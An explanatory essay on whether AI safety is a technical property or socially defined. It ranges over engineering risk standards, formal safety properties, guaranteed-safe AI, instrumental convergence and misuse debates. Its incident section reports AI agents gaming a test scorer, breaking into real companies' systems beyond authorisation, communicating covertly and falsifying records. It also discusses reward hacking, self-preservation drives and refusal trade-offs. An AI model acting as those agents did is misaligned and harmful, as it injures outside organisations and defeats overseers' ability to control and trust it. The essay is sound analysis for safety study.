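# Whether AI safety is a technical property or a socially defined category

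## What "safety" means in engineering, in computing and in AI

AI safety is the prevention of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The term is also used for a property that an AI system has or lacks, for the research field that studies that property, and for a category in laws and company policies. Some hold that a system is dangerous or not regardless of what anyone calls it, and that the field and the laws are attempts to deal with that fact. Others think researchers, companies, governments and journalists decide what the term covers, so what counts as a safety problem can change depending on who decides.

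Both sides of the argument about AI safety use a word that engineers defined decades earlier. The engineers' definition combines a measurement with a social judgement, so each side can find some support in it.

### The engineering definition

Engineers can call a system safe even if it carries some risk. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the definition that dominates in industry, which is that a safe system is free from, or does not cause, unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. A machine that could cause a brain injury is a safety matter, and so is a cockpit display so crowded that it overloads the pilot, because an overloaded pilot reacts late. An unfair refusal of credit would ordinarily fall outside the definition, however wrong it is. The paper notes that safety scientists have other definitions too, and argues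 that people writing about AI have since stretched the concept to new and milder harms, a process psychologists call concept creep.

The standard vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". In the guide, "acceptable" and "tolerable" mean the same thing.

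A product is safe when the risk that engineers estimate does not exceed the tolerable level in the setting at hand. Engineers can estimate the risk from failure rates, exposure times and injury records, but no instrument could measure the tolerable level from the product. ISO/IEC list several things that can determine that level, including society's current values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and cost-effectiveness.

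To bring a product's risk down to a tolerable level, assessors first identify its likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then its intended use and foreseeable misuse. They list the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal, estimate the risk from each, and compare it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, they reduce it and repeat the process, changing the design first, adding guards second, and relying on warnings to users last. ISO/IEC see a need to review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction in risk economically feasible, so a machine that passes in one decade can fail in the next even if it hasn't changed.

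The wording has changed slightly between editions. In the first, ISO/IEC wrote "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase they took from a 1986 guide to general terms. The reference to society's values dates back to at least the 1999 edition, whose definition remains in the *tolerable risk* entry (2013) of Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. The guide is still in use, and a supplement, IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), covers settings in which people and machines reduce risk together.

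William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a study under the US National Academy of Sciences, is an influential early statement of the same idea. Mitcham, in *Risk and Safety*, quotes its definition: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable". Lowrance split assessing safety into two activities, and Richardson (2004) restates the split for scuba diving in *Dive safety and risk management*. Measuring risk is an objective, scientific activity. Judging whether the risk is acceptable is a value judgement, which measurement alone cannot supply. A diving doctor can estimate the chance of decompression illness for a given dive profile, but a novice, an insurer, an equipment maker and a lawyer may each accept a different level of risk, and a better estimate would not resolve their disagreement.

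In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial about Lowrance's book, Davis (1976) told scientists that they cannot evaluate safety. They can measure or estimate risk, and then the public or its representatives must decide whether the thing is safe. Davis still thought experts were necessary, because only people with technical training can estimate the risks properly. He complained that the safety of nuclear power was being decided in headlines almost daily, while nobody yet had complete analyses to compare it with coal.

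Mitcham reports an objection from Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger to the judging half of Lowrance's scheme. They added the condition that whoever accepts a risk must have adequate knowledge of it. A dust that causes cancer is not made safe by workers who put up with it because nobody told them of the danger. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected to the whole approach. Older safety campaigns aimed to get rid of a workplace danger or a health hazard, and he thought that talk of acceptable risk replaced this plain goal with "studying, weighing, comparing, and judging". His objection concerns the definition's effect on public argument and leaves open whether the definition is correct, but it shows that people can contest the definition itself on political grounds.

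Measuring risk is less reliable than the word "objective" suggests. Insurers have long records of car accidents, but there may be none for a new and complicated technology. Mitcham, citing the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, says formal risk assessments are usually wrong by a factor of 10,000 to 1,000,000, mostly by predicting too few deaths. That figure can hardly apply where good accident statistics exist, but an AI system with abilities that no earlier system had is much more like the new technology than the car. Such uncertainty is not a social judgement, though, because R may have a true value even if it is very hard to estimate.

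### Safety in computing

When software injures someone, it usually does so through equipment it controls, such as a brake or a valve, so computing adopted the engineering definition of safety wherever programs run physical equipment. Fearnley and Habli cite the international standard IEC 61508, which governs electrical and programmable electronic systems with safety functions, and its adaptation for road vehicles, ISO 26262. Under this approach, safety depends on context, so the same controller may be safe in one machine and unsafe in another.

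Computer scientists also use "safety" in a purely mathematical sense. In 1977 Leslie Lamport, who worked on proving programs correct, introduced the term "safety property" for a requirement that some stated bad thing never happens, such as "two trains never occupy the same stretch of track at the same time". Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined the term formally in 1985. In their definition, a run is the infinite sequence of states that a program passes through, and a requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. Once two trains have occupied the same stretch of track at the same time, nothing they do afterwards can undo the violation. "Every train eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a train that has not yet arrived might still do so.

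A program either satisfies such a requirement or it doesn't, and a proof can settle the matter without anyone judging what is tolerable. This is the clearest sense in which safety is technical. But it depends on a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do or must never do, and somebody has to choose what goes into it. For example, mathematics can't determine whether a specification should prohibit train collisions but allow late trains.

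### Where the label "AI safety" came from

Concern about the dangers of AI predates the term "AI safety". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), warned that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces today's concern with human extinction back to that period. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. From 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly AI", a system whose goals would stay benevolent towards humans however capable it became. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership.

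All of this concerned machines that did not exist. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, most of them at Google and OpenAI, tied the label to ordinary machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data or from rewards. They took as their subject accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and they used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

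- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess covers the mess up, or shuts off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin a sweet wrapper and keep a lost phone, but its owner hasn't time to check every such decision.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping techniques, but it should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
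- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office become dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) does not list extinction among its problems, and an engineer in 1976 would have recognised the type of problem it describes. The paper treats privacy, fairness and deliberate abuse as related topics outside its scope. This drew a boundary around AI safety as the term was gaining ground among machine-learning researchers. The boundary was not necessarily arbitrary, since reward hacking and unfair lending may well need different remedies.

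Accounts of the field's origins differ accordingly. Fearnley and Habli report that some researchers trace it to systems engineering, while others class it as a special case of safety engineering. Wang traces the branch concerned with extinction to cybernetics and transhumanism, a movement for transforming human beings through technology. Both accounts may be true, since the label "AI safety" covers work from both traditions. But the typical harm in the engineering tradition is a product injuring someone during normal operation, while in the other it is a machine that nobody can control any longer.

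Social networks and marketplaces were meanwhile using "safety" in another sense. Their "trust and safety" teams remove fraud, harassment and illegal material, and AI companies extended this usage to chatbots. A chatbot's "safety filter" is typically a program that blocks requests or answers about subjects such as self-harm, sex or weapons. A chatbot that passes every such filter could still resist correction by its operators, while one that writes obscene text could remain entirely under their control. The claim that a new model is "safer" may therefore be true of content moderation and false of control, or the reverse, and companies do not always specify which they mean.

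Governments took up the label in earnest in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that focused mainly on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute at about the same time, and both have since renamed theirs.

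### A property, a field and a policy category

Because of this history, the term can refer to a property of a system, a research field or a policy category, which change for different reasons. "This model is unsafe" describes a property of a system, which changes when engineers alter the system or someone puts it to a new use. "She works in AI safety" refers to a research field, which changes when researchers take up new questions. Fearnley and Habli include in this field work on robustness, deliberate attacks against models, inputs unlike the training data, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. "The bill is about AI safety" refers to a policy category, which legislators can change quickly.

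People in this dispute often cite evidence about one thing to support a conclusion about another. Fearnley and Habli observe that there is no clear consensus on what a safe AI system is, which is a fact about the research field. People can disagree for a long time about how to define a real property, so their disagreement doesn't by itself show that the property doesn't exist.

Wang offers a harder case by comparing two policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed shortly after Wang wrote, dealt instead with models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang is right that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other, so the policy category had no single meaning. But the model's behaviour is the same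 whichever document is used to judge it. The example doesn't settle whether calling that model "safe" means anything definite before someone has chosen which harms count.

### What "socially defined" can mean

The philosopher Ian Hacking met the same difficulty in arguments over whether gender, illness or quarks are "socially constructed". In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), he asked what exactly people were calling constructed. He separated objects, which are in the world in a commonsense way, from ideas, in which he included classifications. One of his examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees. War and persecution drive women from their homes, and these are obviously social events. The interesting claim is that lawyers, officials and campaigners put together the classification "woman refugee" and could have put it together differently. Explaining how they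 did so does not imply that the women, or the dangers they fled, are any less real.

Hacking's question separates three claims about safety. The weakest is that people choose the word. ISO/IEC advise writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk, though the helmet protects equally well under either name. People choose every word in the language, so this claim is trivial, and no one in the dispute has reason to deny it. Hacking adds that calling something constructed is pointless when everyone already knows that it came from social arrangements, so he would expect a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve to be silly. Merely observing that legislators wrote the legal category of AI safety is pointless for the same reason.

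A more serious claim is that people choose which real hazards get attention. During the week of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (fabricated images), and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes this as a challenge to the summit's main concern with existential risk, and as a way of asking whose safety is at stake. Harris objected to a classification that treated one real harm as central and another as marginal, but she did not suggest that the danger from advanced models was unreal. In Hacking's terms, the construction applies to the idea and does not change how harmful the objects are.

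Classifications still affect the people and things they classify. Hacking points out that in Canada, a woman may face deportation if officials do not class her as a refugee, and women learn which characteristics they have to show. AI models don't learn about their category in this way, but their makers do. They can train a model against whatever the current tests count as unsafe, so a decision about what counts as unsafe can change the model itself.

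The most ambitious claim is that whether a thing is safe depends partly on a social judgement. Suppose an automatic braking system causes one injury in every ten million miles, and regulators who used to tolerate that rate now tolerate only half of it. On ISO/IEC's definition, the system was safe before the decision and is unsafe after it, though its hardware, software and injury rate are unchanged. The judgement is part of what being safe consists in, although the system and the injuries exist independently of it.

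Safety can depend on social institutions and still be a matter of fact. Hacking, adapting a distinction from the philosopher John Searle, gives the example of rent. Rent would not exist without human institutions, yet a tenant who owes $850 on the first of the month owes it as a matter of fact. Hacking doesn't discuss safety standards, but the comparison fits them well. A tolerable level of risk exists only within a society, but once that level exists, a product either exceeds it or does not, and everyone involved can be mistaken about which.

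The dispute over AI safety is about which hazards count and how much risk is tolerable. Someone who believes that safety is a technical property can grant nearly everything about the social choice of hazards, since a neglected danger still exists. It is harder for them to grant that safety depends on a judgement of tolerable risk. If that judgement is part of the definition, inspecting an AI system alone could not establish that it is safe. A defender of the technical view then has to show either that the definition doesn't need the judgement or that, for the worst dangers, the judgement is too obvious to dispute.

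## The case that safety is a technical property of AI systems

People who treat safety as a technical property start from behaviour. In a given situation, an AI system will either delete files or leave them alone, and it will either stop when its operator tells it to or carry on. What it does depends on how its makers built it, how they trained it and which tools they gave it. Deleted files would still be lost even if a legislature stopped classifying their deletion as a safety problem. On this view, a safety researcher can find out whether a system is safe without asking a regulator, just as a chemist can find out whether a substance is flammable.

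*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines the problem as getting AI systems to reliably avoid harmful or dangerous behaviour. It includes discrimination and surveillance among the risks, alongside human extinction, and argues that these concerns lead to similar technical challenges. For example, designers may specify something other than what they intend, or a system may fail to adopt a goal they specified correctly. Researchers have worked on both challenges at length without finding a convincing solution, which the paper takes as a sign that the problem is technically hard. This is some evidence that the problem isn't merely verbal, since people could solve a verbal problem by changing the words.

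"Harmful" is still a vague word, however, and the technical view needs something more exact to put in its place.

### Requirements that a single run can break

The strictest replacement is the safety property of computer science, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put into symbols. Let σ be a run of a program, and let a property P be the set of runs that satisfy some requirement. Write σᵢβ for the first i states of σ followed by any infinite sequence of states β. Then P is a safety property if:

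*for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.*

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, might be required never to delete a file outside its project folder. If its 500th action deletes such a file, restoring it later from a backup would help the owner, but the agent would still have broken the requirement.

Alpern and Schneider call a requirement such as "the agent eventually reports its results" a liveness property, because no finite stretch of behaviour can break it. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An instruction to finish the job without touching other people's files therefore combines a safety property (not touching the files), which an observer can catch the agent breaking, with a liveness property (finishing the job), which only the whole run could break.

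The split is practical because the two parts need different proofs. To prove a safety property, an engineer shows that the program starts in an acceptable state and that no step takes it from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. The program therefore never reaches an unacceptable state, however long it runs.

But the definition requires only that the "bad thing" be discrete, meaning that it happens at an identifiable point. "Never print the letter e" therefore qualifies as a safety property. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition was correct, because "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts". Whoever writes the requirement decides what counts as bad. Someone who holds the technical view can accept this, because once the requirement exists, whether a program meets it does not depend on anyone's choice.

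### Expected cost and a limit

A strict safety property treats one deleted file in a thousand years the same as one every morning. Designers who cannot get the number of failures down to zero may want to limit it instead, and for this they often use a constrained Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward r, incurs a cost c, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on its present state and its action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π (nothing to do with government policy). If R(π) is the total reward that the designer expects from a policy and C(π) is the total cost, the problem is to

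*maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,*

where d is the highest expected cost that the designer will allow.

As an invented example, suppose a firm gives its coding agent a reward of 1 for each finished task and a cost of 1 for each unauthorised action, such as changing a colleague's code without permission. It can choose between two policies, with these expected totals for a week:

| Policy | Tasks finished | Unauthorised actions | Limit d = 0.5 | Limit d = 3 |
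|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | fails | passes |
| B | 90 | 0.1 | passes | passes |

If the limit is 0.5, only B passes, and the firm gets 90 tasks a week. If the limit is 3, both pass, and the firm should choose A because it finishes ten more tasks. The policies are the same in both cases.

The four expected totals are facts about the agent at this workload. The firm can estimate them by running the agent for enough weeks, and a manager who believes that A averages 0.1 unauthorised actions is mistaken. It is also a fact that A exceeds a limit of 0.5. But the limit itself is not a fact about the agent. Somebody has to choose it and decide which actions carry a cost.

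Whether A is safe therefore depends on d, but B is safer than A wherever the firm sets the limit, because B has the lower expected cost. Engineers can often establish that one system is safer than another while people are still arguing about how safe is safe enough, but only if everyone agrees on what counts as a cost.

A limit also differs from a penalty. If the firm subtracted five tasks from the score for each unauthorised action, A would score 90 and B 89.5, so A would win by finishing more tasks. Under a limit of 0.5, no number of finished tasks can make up for A's two unauthorised actions.

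Expected cost does not reflect how failures are spread over time, which matters most for rare disasters. B's average of 0.1 could mean one unauthorised action every ten weeks or a hundred in a single week out of a thousand, and the expected cost would be the same. A limit on expected cost would also let the firm pick policy A at random in about 21% of weeks and B in the rest, which keeps the expected cost at 0.5 and raises output to about 92 tasks. In roughly one week in five, the firm would be running the policy that its own limit rules out. A designer who worries about the worst week can limit the probability of a bad outcome, or go back to a strict requirement such as "never more than three unauthorised actions in one run".

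### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing can establish such averages for the most capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. Engineers with a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to offer similar grounds for confidence, and they call systems with a quantitative guarantee "guaranteed safe".

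Such a guarantee needs three components:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

For the coding agent, the specification might require that no action interrupts a hospital's records service. The text of a command to delete a database doesn't show whether a hospital depends on that database, so the world model has to trace the command's consequences. The verifier then checks proposed actions against the model and supplies the proof or the bound. The agent can remain a black box, since the proof concerns only what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" more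 broadly than Alpern and Schneider, to refer to the most important specifications of correct behaviour.

The world model is the least plausible part. Engineers already write adequate ones by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know the surroundings well, but nobody could do this for the world economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that machine learning could generate some models for experts to audit. Where people are involved, the model could list a range of things they might do, and the verifier would have to check the specification against all of them.

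One reply to the objection that the world is too complicated is that the guarantee can include the model's own unreliability. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound weakens quickly as n grows. If ε is 0.001, it falls to about 37% after a thousand steps, which a coding agent can take in an afternoon.

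They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against people must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an agent needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the consequences of every action the agent might take. The agent's predictions may also take a form that no human can audit. Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people inspect them.

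*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that computers can analyse formally, and cites research in which the simplified model's error can be measured. However, Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe. Mistakes in what the system observes, remembers or chooses to do can also lead to unsafe decisions, and later updates can preserve those mistakes.

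The specification raises a different problem because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, people disagree about what counts as "harm" in borderline cases. Their definition also requires a specification to encode society's criteria for risk, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The most ambitious technical programme thus depends on a social decision from the outset. Once people have made that decision, though, the validity of a proof does not depend on what they want.

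### Why a capable system might seek access and resources

These definitions give no reason to expect a capable AI system to do anything dangerous. The main argument that it might is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro (in 2008) and later Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means.

Suppose one agent plans ahead to prove theorems and another to sell shoes. More computing power, money, information and access to other machines would help both. Both also have a reason to stay switched on, because neither can pursue its goal once it is off. A good enough planner will discover that gaining resources and staying on help it reach its goal, even if nobody programmed it to want power. It will do both unless its goals, training or surroundings prevent it. One possible safeguard is corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

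This argument appeals to proponents of the technical view because it doesn't depend on malice or on what people label as safe. The danger comes from a system pursuing a goal well, so it would exist even in a society that had never heard of AI safety.

However, the argument depends on the system and its goals. A system that adds two numbers gains nothing from a second data centre, and an agent that pursues its goal half-heartedly, or only for a few minutes, gains little from extra resources. What holds for most possible goals may also not hold for the particular goals and habits that training produces. A defender can answer that developers are competing to build agents that work on hard tasks for days, and that extra access would help those agents the most.

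### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one intended weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution.

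OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Other agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

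According to an early account in Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the flag or knew how to get it, but expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. An AI classifier examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. It classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60, and task solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for roughly 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they considered the two motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI still describes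 the search for solutions as a primary motive. It adds that the scorer it used did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

Much of this fits instrumental convergence. The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and they sought access, information and credentials that would have been useful for many other goals. OpenAI writes that some agents began to pursue capabilities that were "instrumentally useful" to the group.

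Other behaviour fits the simple argument less well. That argument predicts that an agent will protect its own run, but some agents gave up their remaining chance of success so that other agents could learn from the result. Others joined the attack with no clear idea of how it would help. Training may explain part of this. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. The company also thinks that unauthorised communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together. If so, the agents may have been following learned habits more than working out what would help them reach their goals. The technical view does not depend much on which explanation is right, because both place a large part of the cause in the models and their training.

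OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In each case the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

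- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and did not stop on that account. It obtained access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the setting was simulated.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

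The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also had an incident when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was testing with some safeguards off.

These figures cannot be used to rank the developers. Ten runs in 122 is a far higher rate than six in 141,006, but the first rate comes from a single challenge with live internet access and the second from a large collection of different tests. The figures do show that an average gives little information about rare failures. Anthropic's rate was about one run in 23,500, but one of its six runs put malicious code on 15 machines.

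### Were the failures there before anyone classified them?

A critic of the technical view can object that whether an action is "unauthorised" depends on what people have permitted. Had Hugging Face hired OpenAI to test its defences, the same agents could have sent the same commands to the same servers, and everyone would have called it a security audit. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by inspecting the agents. Similarly, if both of policy A's weekly unauthorised actions in the invented coding example are changes to a colleague's code, and the colleague decides to allow them, A's cost falls from 2 to 0 even though the agent keeps making exactly the same changes. The critic concludes that the agents had not failed at anything until people drew a boundary and judged that the agents had crossed it.

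The British incident is the best case for this. According to OpenAI, the institute intended its agents to attack only a simulated network. Its prompt identified that network and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Calling the agents' actions "unsanctioned" therefore compares them with an intention that the testers had only partly told the agents about. Anthropic also made a judgement when it classified its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and it admits that the distinction isn't sharp.

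The dates support the view that safety is a technical property. OpenAI did not intend its agents to have internet access in these experiments, but by its timeline an agent got it on 26 May. A team at the company saw signs of this in late May, but those who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first breach. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the run had broken the requirement beyond repair before the people in charge found out.

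Hugging Face had meanwhile noticed the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it managed to reach had detected nothing. It is hard to see how people could discover a failure late, or miss it altogether, if it came into existence only when they classified it.

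The boundary also existed beforehand. People create permissions, much as they create the rent in Hacking's example, but when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, the company had not given them permission. The agents had some access to this fact. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A few others called it unethical and declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that such objections seldom changed what agents did, and that over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in. Written reasoning may be an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behaviour, but the difference between the agents that refused and those that went ahead is visible in their actions.

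The critic is right that nobody can tell from an agent alone whether its actions were unauthorised. But the intrusion had happened, without permission, before anyone decided whether to call it a safety failure. Defenders of the technical view can still claim that, once a boundary exists, whether an agent crosses it is a matter of fact. This claim is about the relation between the agent and the boundary, so it is weaker than the claim that safety lies in the system by itself. It also works less well where the testers left the boundary vague.

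One incident cannot show whether an agent has a lasting tendency to cross boundaries. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. If the behaviour recurs under stated conditions, it is a tendency that engineers can measure, although they may have to guard against interference from the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some entries, mostly in small experiments.

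After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The tendency can therefore be measured, but the result applies to the model together with its set-up.

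## The case that safety depends on how and where a system is used

Some researchers think safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, which includes the model, the software around it, the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. If a model attacks its surroundings a hundred times less often in one set-up than in another, they argue, it has no single level of safety. They still agree with the technical view that danger is a matter of fact that people can investigate.

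### Requests that look the same

The best-known version of this view is about misuse. It comes from two computer scientists at Princeton University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their argument has two premises:

1. Whether an answer does harm usually depends on the context in which somebody uses it.
2. The model does not have that context, and a person with bad intentions can keep it that way.

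The model therefore cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so working on the model alone cannot make it safe against misuse.

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. One might warn an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link, and an honest colleague might send exactly the same words. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and someone can ask a model to write the email without showing it the page. The only way to guarantee that a model never helps with phishing would be for it to refuse to write emails at all.

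Disinformation works in a similar way. Even if a model never wrote a false sentence, a user could have it summarise true news stories and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which smarter models would not necessarily overcome. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which the essay appeared, remarked that companies claiming to be approaching human-level intelligence lead people to expect a human understanding of context, but a human copywriter who received the same request couldn't tell what the email was for either. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that safety systems which try to consider context typically infer it from the request itself, where an adversary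 can make it up.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking than to misuse. They also allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

They recommend putting most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. In 2024 they judged that models anyone can download added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but a substantial risk of sexual images made without consent. Such estimates can go out of date quickly. Two years later, closed models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

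Their other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor see no point in testing whether people can misuse a particular model, because people can misuse any model. They want testers to find out what new things attackers can do with it, while there is still time to prepare. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that builds the best possible attack may discover a danger it cannot fix by changing the model.

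### When refusing everyone makes sense

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system or its deployment. He thought that choosing where to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option do not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can rarely answer a safety question by examining a model. O'Keefe claims that changing the model is sometimes right. Both claims can be true, because even when a model has no information about its users, it may be best for it to refuse them all if the worst of them could do enough damage.

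A simple calculation shows when this is so. Suppose that a fraction p of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Let H be the average extra harm from answering one of them, and B the average benefit from answering one of the others. If the model cannot tell them apart, refusing everyone is better than answering everyone when

*pH > (1 − p)B.*

Here are some invented figures, with harm and benefit in the same units:

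| Request | p | H | B | Harm, pH | Benefit, (1 − p)B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive email, anonymous user | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | about 1 | answer |
| Detailed weapons instructions, anonymous user | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | about 10 | refuse |
| Detailed weapons instructions, verified defence laboratory | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | about 10 | answer |

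Narayanan and Kapoor are right that refusing to write the email would do more harm than good, and that case needs a defence other than refusal. O'Keefe is right that a developer can sensibly train the model to refuse to give the weapons instructions, even though the model has no more information about this user than about the one who wanted an email. But the best response to the same request changes once somebody has checked who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes such checks, for example confirming that a user belongs to a particular institution.

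Narayanan and Kapoor accept the trade-off in one case. They originally listed sexual images made without consent among their exceptions, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether anyone consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make a model refuse all requests for nude images, because refusing an innocent request for one does less harm than wrongly refusing to write an email.

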